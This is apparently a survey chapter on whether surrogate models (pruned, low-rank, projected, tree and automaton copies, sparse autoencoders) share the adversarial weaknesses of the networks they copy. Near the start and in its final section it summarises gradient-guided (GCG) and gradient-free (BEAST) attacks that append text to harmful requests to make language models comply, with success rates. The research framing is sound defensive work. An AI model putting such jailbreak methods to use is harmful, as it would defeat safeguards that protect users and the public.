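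*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect a network to be easier to fool when whole neurons can be removed from it. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons with weights of equal size. If the same total of squared weights is instead spread evenly over only four neurons, each of their weights is five times as large, so the same small change to every input can change each of those neurons' outputs five times as much.

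Barsbey and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and report the predicted vulnerability in experiments, including after adversarial training. They derive a similar bound for low-rank layers. The argument applies to any network that is easy to compress, even if it is never compressed, so the original may already have the weakness and the pruned copy would inherit it. The effect could be weaker if pruning or retraining also makes the remaining weights smaller overall.

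### Training a language model against its pruned copy

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use the shared weaknesses to reduce the computation needed to make language models more robust. Their models classify text, for example by judging whether a film review is positive. The training method perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of the text. Finding a perturbation with eight steps of PGD takes about two thirds of the computation, so they find it on a pruned copy and then train the full model with that perturbation. The pruned copy is both a surrogate and the attacker's substitute.

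The copy leaves out neurons with low scores. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, taken as an absolute value and summed over a sample of texts. A high score means the neuron is active and changing it would affect the loss.

Their theorem explains when an attack on the copy will work on the full model. At each step of the attack, let a_j be the activation of neuron j and r_j its gradient. The omitted part is

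M = √(Σ (a_j r_j)²), summed over the neurons left out.

Following the copy's gradient instead of the full model's makes each step of the attack less effective. The theorem shows that, with high probability and apart from a small remainder, the total loss of progress is at most a constant times the step size times the sum of M over all steps. **If the omitted neurons carry little of the gradient, the copy and the full model have nearly the same weak directions.**

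Suppose a network has four neurons with contributions a_j r_j of 9, 3, 1 and 1. The square root of the sum of their squares is 9.6. A copy that leaves out one of the smallest has M = 1, about a tenth of 9.6, and is sure to give the attacker useful directions. A copy that leaves out the largest is also missing a quarter of the neurons, but it has M = 9, or 94% of 9.6, and may not give the attacker useful directions.

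He and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. They trained the full model against different pruned copies, then attacked it directly with GCG, which uses gradients to find text that changes the model's answer when added to the end of a review.

| Neurons left out of the copy | Attack success on the full model after training |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, lowest scores | 33% |
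| 50%, lowest scores | 89% |
| 75%, lowest scores | 95% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 95% |

Without any defence, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Training against a copy with its lowest-scoring quarter removed worked nearly as well as training against the full model and used about 20% less computation. Training against a copy with a random quarter removed gave almost no protection.

These figures measure transfer only indirectly, through how much the full model benefits from the training. They also look inconsistent with the results for the brain-signal networks, where attacks still transferred almost fully after half the weights were removed. Retraining may explain the difference. Rehman and Shafique retrained their pruned copies, whereas He and colleagues leave neurons out while computing the attack. A copy with half its neurons missing and no retraining may no longer imitate the full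 model even on ordinary text, and its attacks would then fail because of low fidelity.

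## Low-dimensional surrogates

Unlike pruning, which deletes individual weights, a low-dimensional surrogate discards whole directions of the input. Moving the input along one of these directions doesn't change the surrogate's answer, so an attack that relies on them should fail against the surrogate. This is the simplest form of the lost-information explanation, and we can use a linear model to see how far it holds.

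### A projection, step by step

Suppose the original scores an image x by the weighted sum w·x, where w has length 1, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. Suppose also that all ordinary images lie in a flat subspace of the space of possible images. The surrogate first projects its input onto this subspace, replacing it with the nearest point there, and then applies the same weights. Projection doesn't change ordinary images, so the surrogate's fidelity on them is 100%.

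Suppose the part of w inside the subspace has length 0.6. The part at right angles to the subspace then has length 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Suppose also that a "yes" image has a score of 0.5 and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1.

The best attack on the original moves the image a distance of 1 directly against w. The original's score falls by 1, to −0.5, and its answer flips. The surrogate responds only to the part of this move inside the subspace, which has length 0.6. Its weights there also have length 0.6, so its score falls by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, to 0.14, and its answer is still right.

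An attacker who knows about the projection can keep the entire change inside the subspace. Moving the image a distance of 1 there, directly opposite to the remaining weights, lowers the surrogate's score by 0.6, to −0.1, so its answer flips too.

| | Attack on the original | Same attack, transferred to the surrogate | Direct attack on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score at a budget of 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
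| Score after the attack | −0.5 | 0.14 | −0.1 |
| Smallest budget that succeeds | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.83 |

The surrogate is harder to fool than the original network, since an attacker needs a budget of 0.83 instead of 0.5. But the transfer test overstates the gain, giving a budget of 1.39. In general, if the surrogate's weights keep a fraction c of their original length, the true gain is a factor of 1/c and the transfer test gives its square, 1/c². Here those factors are 1.7 and 2.8. This agrees with the gradient-alignment formula, because the cosine between the two models' weights is 0.6 and the transferred attack has 60% of the effect of the direct one.

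The 2δ argument doesn't make the surrogate repeat the original's mistake, because the two scores at the attacked image are 0.64 apart.

### Where the useless weights come from

A trained linear model has weight in directions along which the data never vary because gradient descent leaves the random starting weights unchanged in those directions. Each step adds multiples of some training images to w, so it changes w only inside the subspace.

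*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that standard training leaves two-layer networks with large gradients perpendicular to the subspace containing the data, so small changes in those directions fool them. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the networks harder to fool this way. These changes to training could therefore give the original network some of the benefit of projection without a surrogate.

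*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes the same effect geometrically. Many straight boundaries can separate two classes equally well, but a tilted one runs closer to the data. The paper argues that this closeness causes adversarial examples, regardless of how many dimensions the images have. In its worked example, projection removes the tilt, and the boundary's distance to the data increases from 0.5 to 0.83.

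### When discarding directions costs nothing

Real data rarely lie exactly in a flat subspace, so a designer has to choose which directions to give up. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, prove that one choice is free under certain conditions. They study multi-index models, in which the number y to be predicted depends on only k directions of the input:

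E[y | x] = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x)

They measure robustness by the adversarial risk, which is the average squared error when an attacker makes the worst change of length ε or less to each input:

AR(f) = E[max (f(x + δ) − y)²], with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The proof turns any predictor f into a low-dimensional surrogate h, which keeps the k target directions and averages f's predictions over all the others. Letting the attacker of f move the input only within the target directions can't raise f's risk. Under such an attack, f's prediction is h's prediction plus a deviation that averages to zero, so the deviation can only add to the squared error. An attacker of h gains nothing by moving the input in other directions, because h doesn't depend on them, so AR(h) ≤ AR(f).

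For example, let y = x₁ and f = x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₂ is unrelated standard normal noise. Averaging over x₂ gives h = x₁. With ε = 1, the adversarial risk is 1 for h and about 2.39 for f.

The result requires the target directions to be statistically independent of the discarded ones. If x₂ always equals x₁, for example, the target y = x₁ still depends on one direction, but (x₁ + x₂)/2 predicts it just as well. The weight vector of this average has length 0.71 instead of 1, so an attacker needs a 41% larger change to shift the prediction equally far. Dropping x₂ would lose that robustness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so image data probably violate the independence condition.

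Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also show that the result can fail for norms other than the Euclidean norm, and they leave open which projection is best when the budget limits the largest change to any pixel. Under that kind of budget, projection can make the score much more sensitive to attack. For example, if the original's w has a weight of 1 on one of 784 pixels and 0 on the rest, a projection could turn this into a weight of 0.36 on that pixel and about 0.017 on each of the others. The length still falls from 1 to 0.6, as in the worked example. But an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and that sum rises from 1 to 13.8.

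The theorem also applies to squared error, not classification, and it doesn't rule out attacks along the remaining directions. If y = u·x for a unit vector u, moving the input by ε along u changes a perfect predictor's output by ε. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues therefore find the target directions by ordinary training and then train the final layer adversarially. In simulations with 100 inputs and one target direction, this gave considerably lower error under attack than training all layers adversarially from the start.

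### Principal components as a defence

Outside such simulations, nobody knows the target directions in advance. A common substitute is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, kept only the leading components of each input and trained a new classifier on them using the true labels. Classifiers trained this way are not strictly surrogates, but they test the same mechanism.

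They had good reason to expect a gain. A component that varies a hundred times less than another needs a weight a hundred times larger to influence the score equally. An attacker can exploit that large weight by changing the component slightly. In a linear SVM trained on MNIST, many of the components that varied least did have large weights.

On MNIST, keeping 80 of the 784 components lowered the SVM's clean accuracy only from 91.5% to 90.6%. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a direct attack fooled the unprotected SVM on 99% of the images it had classified correctly. The same adversarial examples fooled the protected SVM on 2% of images, and a direct attack fooled it on about 20%. Protection raised the budget needed to fool 60% of images by a factor of 25 for transferred examples, but only by a factor of 6 for a direct attack. Under the squaring rule, a true gain of 6 would appear as 36. The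 observed 25 is lower, but Bhagoji and colleagues retrained the SVM after projecting the data, so its new weights aren't just a projection of the old ones.

The gains were smaller for a network with two hidden layers. With 40 components, the direct attacks needed budgets 1.5 to 2.2 times larger. For a convolutional network, Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal improvement.

They also tried a softer method that keeps every component but shrinks those with little variation, so that the classifier needs very large weights to use them. A single-step attack with a budget of 1 succeeded 17.1% of the time against this method, compared with 16.7% when components were dropped and 41.4% for the unprotected network. At a budget of 1.5, the softer method did slightly better than dropping components. The softer method is reversible, so it discards no information. The benefit therefore seems to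 come from discouraging large weights on minor components, whether or not the classifier can still use them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked this defence directly with a stronger, many-step method. They trained 26 fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to fool used 25 components, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the network that used all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and less accurate.

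To test whether projection could help a convolutional network too, they projected each image onto its leading components, turned the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on those images. It was no more robust than one trained on the unprojected images. One possible reason is that a convolutional network doesn't rely much on the minor components, so removing them makes little difference. In any case, the threefold gain was over an unusually weak starting point.

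Carlini and Wagner also explain why adversarial changes had seemed to be concentrated in the minor components. In MNIST images, the pixels near the border are almost always black, so the last components consist mainly of those pixels. Attacks tend to brighten these pixels slightly, which makes the last components stand out. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, the attack still succeeded when it could change only the leading components.

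*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) concludes that dimension reduction is a poor way to protect image classifiers, because they need detailed information. It applies dimension reduction to novelty detection instead, where a model only has to recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Low-rank layers

A designer can also discard directions inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Low-rank compression replaces this matrix with a product of smaller ones that lets only r directions through, which can save most of the memory. But the remaining directions can still amplify an attack. Barsbey and colleagues' bound for low-rank layers was already a reason to worry about this.

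*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) focuses on the condition number of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer stretches any direction it doesn't map to zero, divided by the smallest. The product of these numbers over all layers, together with similar numbers for the activation functions, is an upper bound on how much a relative change can grow between the input and the output.

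In one layer of the image network VGG16, the stretch factors ranged from 0.94 to 1.86, a condition number of 1.97. In a low-rank version with half as many directions, they ranged from 0.82 to 2.78, which gives 3.38. The compressed layer had fewer directions to attack but stretched the strongest one further. Schotthöfer and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that pulls the stretch factors towards a common value:

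R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖

S is the small matrix in the middle of the compressed layer, I is the identity matrix, and α² is the average of the squared stretch factors. The penalty is zero when S stretches all directions equally.

They removed about 95% of VGG16's parameters and tested the compressed network on UCM, a set of aerial photographs. They attacked it with a Euclidean version of FGSM. For the transfer test, they made the adversarial examples on the uncompressed network.

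| Network | Clean | Direct, ε = 0.1 | Direct, ε = 0.3 | Transferred, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 94.40% | 76.40% | 54.96% | not applicable |
| Low-rank | 93.92% | 72.41% | 43.39% | 91.81% |
| Low-rank with penalty | 94.61% | 78.68% | 53.30% | 92.47% |

On transferred examples, the plain low-rank network lost only about two points of accuracy, while the uncompressed network lost eighteen. Under direct attack, however, the low-rank network was easier to fool than the uncompressed one. A tester who saw only the transfer results in the last column would have wrongly concluded that it was harder to fool. In the worked example, by contrast, the transfer test exaggerated a real gain.

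Schotthöfer and colleagues attribute the transfer result to the distance between the two networks' weights. They present it as a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. That may be useful in practice, but it supports the rival explanation.

The penalty recovered roughly what was lost through compression, and the differences between the penalised and uncompressed networks are within the variation between training runs. On a vision transformer, the penalty recovered only part of the loss. At ε = 0.3, compression lowered accuracy from 89.71% to 62.45%, and the penalty raised it to 69.94%. On CIFAR-10, however, the penalised transformer was more accurate than the uncompressed one at the same ε, with 38.05% against 32.09%.

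These are single-step attacks, and the gains from Lin and colleagues' similar penalty largely disappeared under PGD. The apparent gains were much larger under another attack, Mixup. As its budget grew thirtyfold, the accuracy of the penalised VGG16 on CIFAR-10 fell only from 87.62% to 81.26%, while that of the uncompressed network fell from 71.51% to 16.12%. Schotthöfer and colleagues suspect that the penalty counters Mixup's rescaling of the image, but they didn't test this. The attack may also be failing for other reasons, since the much larger budget made it only slightly stronger against the penalised network.

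### Models that stand in for a simulator

The reactor study, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, also tests a model that is low-dimensional at its output, though this model copies a physical simulator rather than a neural network. The study uses four neural operators, networks that map one physical profile to another, to predict the pressure and flow in a heat exchanger. They take 102 inputs (the speed and temperature at the inlet and the heat at 100 points along the wall) and return 15,908 values. One of them, POD-DeepONet, predicts 32 coefficients and uses them to combine 32 fixed patterns, found by a method closely related to principal component analysis.

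The attacker could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with other plausible values. An attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 30%. The researchers compared PGD with differential evolution, which needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, combines them into new ones, and retains those that move the prediction further.

On POD-DeepONet, PGD succeeded in 0% to 6% of cases and the gradient-free search in 34%. On the full test set of 310 cases, the search succeeded in 24.5% to 29.6%. PGD was clearly malfunctioning, because its success rate fell from 6% to 0% when the attacker could change three inputs instead of one, even though one-input attacks were still allowed. Random changes, with 50 tries per case, succeeded in up to 8.7% of cases. The paper attributes PGD's failure to nearly flat gradients, so this is gradient masking in a model not designed as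 a defence.

POD-DeepONet was the easiest of the four models to attack when one input was changed, but the hardest when ten were, because the attacks' success rate against it hardly rose while the rate against another design, S-DeepONet, reached 100%. Nearly all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is to a single input, so changing more inputs adds little. The paper calls this sensitivity weak, based on an average over all 102 inputs. But if one input accounts for almost all of it, the model's sensitivity to that input is about a hundred times the average.

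According to the paper, the 32 patterns also limit how far an attack can move the prediction. The largest shift was 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, compared with 62.8% for S-DeepONet. This limit can explain why attacks rarely got far past the 30% threshold. But it doesn't make small errors harder to cause, and changing a single input could shift the prediction by 10% in every test case.

It's doubtful that the low dimension explains much of the cap. MIMONet, a model with no such set of patterns, never went above 38.3% either. The paper's proof of the cap bounds the error by how strongly the coefficients change with the inputs, and the bound doesn't include the number of patterns.

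The 30% is also measured from the model's own prediction on the unaltered input, not from the simulator's output for the altered one. If the inlet speed really changed, the flow would change too, so even a perfect copy of the simulator might fail this test. The measure suits cases where someone tampers with a sensor while the plant stays the same. It doesn't show whether a model is more fragile than the simulator it copies.

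### Inheriting sensitivity through derivatives

A theorem in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* addresses that comparison. Let G be the original and f the surrogate. Suppose that, near some input, their outputs differ by at most η and their derivatives by at most Lη, where L is a constant. Let s be the rate at which G's output changes with its most influential input. An attacker who changes that input by ε then moves the surrogate's output by at least

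ε(s − Lη) − O(ε²)

The last term allows for curvature. If s is 5, the derivatives differ by at most 0.1, and the attacker changes the input by 0.2, then the surrogate's output moves by at least 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, minus the curvature term. As the surrogate gets more accurate, this lower bound approaches the original's response of 1.

The paper presents this as an impossibility result for robust neural operators, but the argument doesn't require G to be a simulator. If G is a network, a surrogate that copies its values and derivatives also copies its sensitivity. Where the network is insensitive, the surrogate is too, because its derivatives can't be much larger than the network's.

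A surrogate can closely match a network's values without matching its gradients. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. In the worked example, the projected model gives the same score as the original on every ordinary image, but their gradients differ by a vector of length 0.8 that is perpendicular to the data. This difference makes the projected model more robust.

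## Decision trees and automata

A small decision tree or automaton fits on a page, and a person can follow every step to its answer, whereas pruned, quantised and low-rank networks are about as hard to read as their originals. A small tree or automaton also has so few parts that a program can often find the smallest change to an input that fools it and prove that no smaller change would work.

### Fitting a tree to a network

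Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. To copy a network, one collects inputs, records the network's answer to each, and trains the tree on those answers instead of the true labels. At every node, the training algorithm tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the answers on each side least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity:

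G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs at the node that the network assigns to class i. The impurity is 0.5 if the network's answers are split evenly between two classes, and 0 if they are all the same.

Copying a network that plays a game takes more care, because one odd move can lead the tree into situations that never occurred when the network played. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore let the tree play, record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and fit a new tree to the enlarged data. They also sample situations more often if the worst move there would greatly lower the score. Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes played the Atari game Pong perfectly, using the positions of objects instead of pixels.

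For a simplified version of Pong with one paddle, a solver could check every possible game. It found a starting position from which the tree lost. When the paddle was made slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree could not lose. The proof covers only the tree, not the network it copies.

### The smallest change that fools a tree

Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs. An attacker can find the smallest change that fools a single tree by measuring the distance from the input to every box with a different class and picking the nearest. If the budget limits the largest change to any feature, the distance to a box is the largest change that any one feature needs to reach it.

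Suppose a tree classifies the input (0.5, 0.3) as harmless. One "harmful" leaf requires x₁ below 0.6 and x₂ of at least 0.7, so reaching it takes a change of 0.4 in x₂. Another requires x₁ of at least 0.6 and x₂ of at least 0.2, so reaching it takes a change of 0.1 in x₁, which is the smallest change that can fool this tree.

Ensembles are harder to attack because their trees vote, and a change that flips one tree may not flip the overall vote. The exact method looks for the smallest change that does, using a solver for mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. The yes-or-no variables record which side of each threshold the input falls on.

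*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this solver to ordinary trees and to trees trained to resist attack. It scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and averages the distances over inputs the model classified correctly.

| Model | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one tree | 0.173 | 0.463 | 94.2% | 94.8% |
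| Diabetes, one tree | 0.060 | 0.203 | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Ionosphere, one tree | 0.096 | 0.358 | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 1,000 trees | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The lack of gradients for FGSM to follow doesn't make trees hard to fool. On average, an attacker can make the ordinary ensemble confuse a 2 with a 6 by changing each pixel by at most 0.064, or about 16 brightness levels out of 255. That is a quarter of the change allowed in many of the MNIST attacks described earlier.

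Weaker attacks would have made the ordinary models look more robust than they are. The greedy tree attack from the 2016 transfer experiments needed an average change of 0.206 on the ordinary diabetes tree, more than three times the true minimum. A tester who relied on it would have thought this tree as robust as the specially trained one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the greedy attack isn't designed to keep the largest change small. On the ordinary MNIST ensemble, a search that used only the model's outputs needed 0.168 instead of 0.064. The exact solver handles only two classes and ran out of time on some of the larger models.

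Chen and colleagues' robust training scores each split by how well it does under attack. An attack can move inputs within ε of the threshold to either side, so the algorithm searches for the arrangement of those inputs that gives the split its worst score. Finding the exact worst case is too slow, so for ensembles it checks only four arrangements, such as moving all of those inputs to the left. In one illustration with ten points, a split on one feature classifies eight correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify all ten. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but still classifies those seven correctly under attack.

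These trees learned from true labels, so they aren't surrogates. But surrogate trees usually come from the same greedy splitting, which, like the split search for the MNIST rules, ignores how close a threshold is to the data. Robust splitting would also work with a network's answers as labels. The resulting tree would sometimes have to disagree with the network near the data, wherever the network is easy to fool.

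### Which inputs the tree learned from

A tree can copy a network only where it has examples of the network's answers. *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (Chowdhury, 2021) measured how much this matters on six small public datasets and four artificial ones. It trained some trees on inputs that resembled the original data, some on inputs spread evenly over the features' full range, and some on a mixture.

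Trees agreed with the network best on the kind of inputs they had learned from. Trees fitted to data-like inputs often agreed poorly with it on evenly spread inputs, and fitting to evenly spread inputs could reduce agreement on the original data. Trees fitted to a mixture of the two agreed well on both kinds for many of the datasets, but not all.

Chowdhury also found that the networks' decision boundaries often ran close to the data. An attacker then needs only a small change to an input to cross the boundary. That change moves the input into a region where a tree fitted to the data had no examples of the network's outputs, so the tree may well classify it differently from the network.

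Take a single feature, with one class at 0.2 and below and the other at 0.8 and above, and a network that switches its answer at 0.25. Tree-fitting software often places a threshold halfway between neighbouring training values, which here is 0.5. The tree and the network agree on all the data. Raising an input from 0.2 to 0.26 fools the network but not the tree, and a direct attack on the tree needs a change of 0.3. This gain is real, but it disappears if the tree learns from evenly spread inputs, because it then finds the network's own threshold of 0.25. **Here, a more faithful tree is easier to fool.**

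With many features, the tree can also be more fragile than the network. Suppose another feature separates the classes perfectly too, but with a gap of only 0.02 between them. The greedy algorithm may split on this feature because it scores both splits equally, and a change of just over 0.01 would then fool the tree. As in the earlier example with two correlated variables, the tree could still pass a transfer test.

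Chowdhury suggests a way to find places where the network's answer changes easily. The method samples 100 points in a small ball around an input, records the network's answers, and fits a tree to them. If the tree has more than one leaf, a decision boundary runs through the ball. A single leaf means all the answers were the same, but it doesn't prove the network robust there, since random points can easily miss an adversarial example.

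### Changing a game agent's mind

Researchers have also used decision trees as the attacker's substitute for the network. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, trained deep networks to play 13 Atari games and copied each network with a decision tree. They first turned every frame into a list of sprites, such as the ball and the paddle, with their positions and velocities. On playthroughs the trees hadn't seen, fidelity ranged from 58.0% for Boxing to 99.9% for Kung Fu Master.

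To see whether the surrogate and the agent relied on the same sprites, they built a version of the surrogate with 100 trees and used it to construct altered game states:

1. They ranked the sprites by their influence on the surrogate's chosen action and kept the top 10%.
2. They followed the first three levels of splits in each tree, which divided the recorded states into eight groups, and drew one state from each group.
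3. They replaced the values of the top sprites with those from the drawn state. With 100 trees, this gave 800 altered states.
4. They kept the one that most reduced the surrogate's support for its original action.

This search never queried the deep agent. When later shown the chosen states, the agent changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms Pacman.

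Sieusahai and Guzdial call these states adversarial examples, but no perturbation budget limits how much they differ from the originals. The ball may end up on the other side of the screen, and a good player should then move differently, so a changed action needn't be a mistake. The result suggests that both models respond to the same important objects, but it doesn't show that they share a weakness.

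Even the evidence for shared objects is limited, because the study has no comparison with randomly chosen sprites, and an agent might change its action after almost any large change to the screen. The agent changed its action 86.0% of the time in Boxing, where the surrogate was least faithful, but less than half as often in Asterix, where fidelity was 95.7%. One would expect the opposite if the result depended on how well the surrogate copied the agent. The study also doesn't report whether the agent switched to the action that the surrogate predicted.

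### Extracting an automaton

Trees suit inputs with a fixed number of features. For text and other sequences, people have long used recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. An automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only a fixed set of states. An automaton with two states can check whether a string has an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1 and accepting the string if it ends in the "even" state.

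One way to turn a recurrent network into an automaton is to group its hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, run the network on many strings and sort the resulting hidden states into K clusters, each of which becomes a state of the automaton. They count how often each symbol takes the network from one cluster to another, keep the most frequent transitions, and merge equivalent states.

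Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton without fixing the number of states in advance. They start with a separate state for each prefix of each sample string. They then merge two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and the cosine similarity between their hidden states is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

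*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the network accepts a given string, which can be answered by running the network. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

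Nobody can run the network on every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query. They group the network's hidden states very coarsely to build a second automaton, then look for a string on which it disagrees with the automaton L* proposed. Running the network on that string shows which automaton is wrong. If the proposed one is wrong, L* uses the string to correct it. If the coarse one is wrong, they split one of its groups in two and compare again.

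### Strings the network gets wrong

Weiss and colleagues extracted an automaton from a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds of starting the extraction, they found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. They found no such string in 400 seconds of random sampling.

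The extraction found each of these strings because the automaton proposed at that point classified it differently from the network. There were seven such disagreements in all, and the automaton was right in three of them. However, L* always takes the network's answer as correct, so it then changed the automaton to accept "25.net" as well. This made the automaton more faithful to the network but less accurate on that string. The procedure didn't end with a robust surrogate either. After three minutes, it had produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

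The method did better on strings of letters with balanced brackets. The automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings and handled brackets nested up to eight deep. The extraction also exposed an unbalanced string that the network accepted. But no automaton can be right at every depth, because counting open brackets without limit takes unlimited states. The network may therefore correctly classify deeper strings that the automaton gets wrong.

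These errors show that an automaton can help an attacker find a network's mistakes, although they are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because nobody started from a correctly classified string and limited the number of changes. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) search for such mistakes deliberately. They check the learned automaton against a stated requirement and use what they find to obtain short strings on which the network violates it. They then repeat a loop in the automaton to extend one such string into a family of suspected failures. The method works best if the automaton reproduces the network's errors.

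Wang and colleagues tested small changes directly on the Tomita languages, seven simple sets of strings of 0s and 1s. The attacker could insert, delete or replace one symbol. Because a single edit can change the right answer, they counted an attack as successful only if the true automaton for the language still gave the original answer and the network didn't.

Most networks withstood this attack almost perfectly on strings of 200 symbols. The exception was the Elman network, the simplest design, on language 3, where an odd run of 1s must be followed by an even run of 0s. It resisted the attack on only 4% of the strings that belong to the language.

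The network may do better on typical strings than that figure suggests. A string of 200 symbols has roughly 500 neighbours one edit away. Suppose the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged for 250 of them, and the network independently misclassifies 1.3% of these. The chance that it gets all 250 right is then 0.987²⁵⁰, or about 4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the strings being longer than those in training, so the edit itself may matter little.

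### Recovering the rule or blurring the network

The true automaton would classify every one of those strings correctly, because it defines the right answer. If someone extracted it from the Elman network, the surrogate would be robust where the network is not, because the extraction would have discarded the network's mistakes. Even a direct attack on the surrogate would fail, since any edit that changed its answer would also change the right answer.

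Extraction can recover the true automaton. With 300 sample strings, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered it in every run for Tomita languages 1 to 6 and in three of five runs for language 7. Their networks were of the same simple type as the one that failed on language 3. But their networks also classified every string correctly in a test on strings longer than those in training, so there may have been no weakness for the automaton to remove. Wang and colleagues, who used a more complex type of network, recovered the true automaton less often, in 75% of attempts overall and 50% for language 3. Neither group attacked an extracted automaton and its network side by side.

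A surrogate can gain robustness this way only if the task has a short exact rule, the network has nearly learned it, and the extraction method leaves out the network's exceptions to the rule. This can fail even when the rule is simple, as it did for the email network, which had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to copy.

If the grouping is too coarse, the automaton copies the network poorly. For Tomita language 2, which consists of repetitions of "ab", Merrill and Tsilivis found that a tolerance of κ = 0.5 merged too many states, so the automaton accepted only the empty string. Wang and colleagues trained one type of network on data with four wrong labels and extracted an automaton that agreed with it on 40% of test strings for language 7. Such automata will sometimes be right where the network is wrong, but only because they disagree with it so often.

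Most language tasks have no true automaton to recover. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) groups the hidden states of text classifiers, including one that detects toxic comments, so that developers can see which words lead to which state. No small set of states defines toxicity, so the resulting automaton can help explain the network but doesn't contain an exact rule that would give the right answer when the network errs.

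An attacker can compute the fewest edits that change such an automaton's decision by finding a shortest path in a graph. Each point in the graph pairs a position in the string with a state of the automaton. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol is a step of length one, and keeping a symbol is a step of length zero. The shortest path to a state with the opposite answer gives the edits. A person would then have to judge whether those edits also changed the meaning of the text.

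### Readable parts inside a language model

Modern language models are far too large to copy as a tree or an automaton, but researchers can replace one of their layers' outputs with a more readable version. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

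ReLU sets negative values to zero. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. The rebuilt activations ĥ only approximate h, so a model that continues from ĥ is a partial surrogate of the original.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on six language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks add text to a harmful request to make the model comply. One was GCG, the gradient-guided attack described earlier, which ran for 500 steps through the autoencoder. The other, BEAST, searches for effective text without gradients. These are the median success rates:

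| Attack | Original models, direct | With autoencoder, direct | Original to a different original | Original to model with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55.0% | 19.05% | 8.75% | 7.50% |
| BEAST | 19.35% | 9.7% | 15.25% | 8.20% |

The models with autoencoders were clearly harder to fool under direct attack. A figure caption in the paper calls these transfer results, but according to the main text and the results table, the attacker worked on the model under test. The improvement under BEAST makes it less likely that gradient masking explains all of the gains, although BEAST was fairly weak even against the original models.

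The GCG transfer results provide much less evidence about the autoencoder. Text made for one original model worked on a different original model only 8.75% of the time, so switching models already accounts for nearly all the protection in the last column. The autoencoder seems to add more protection against BEAST.

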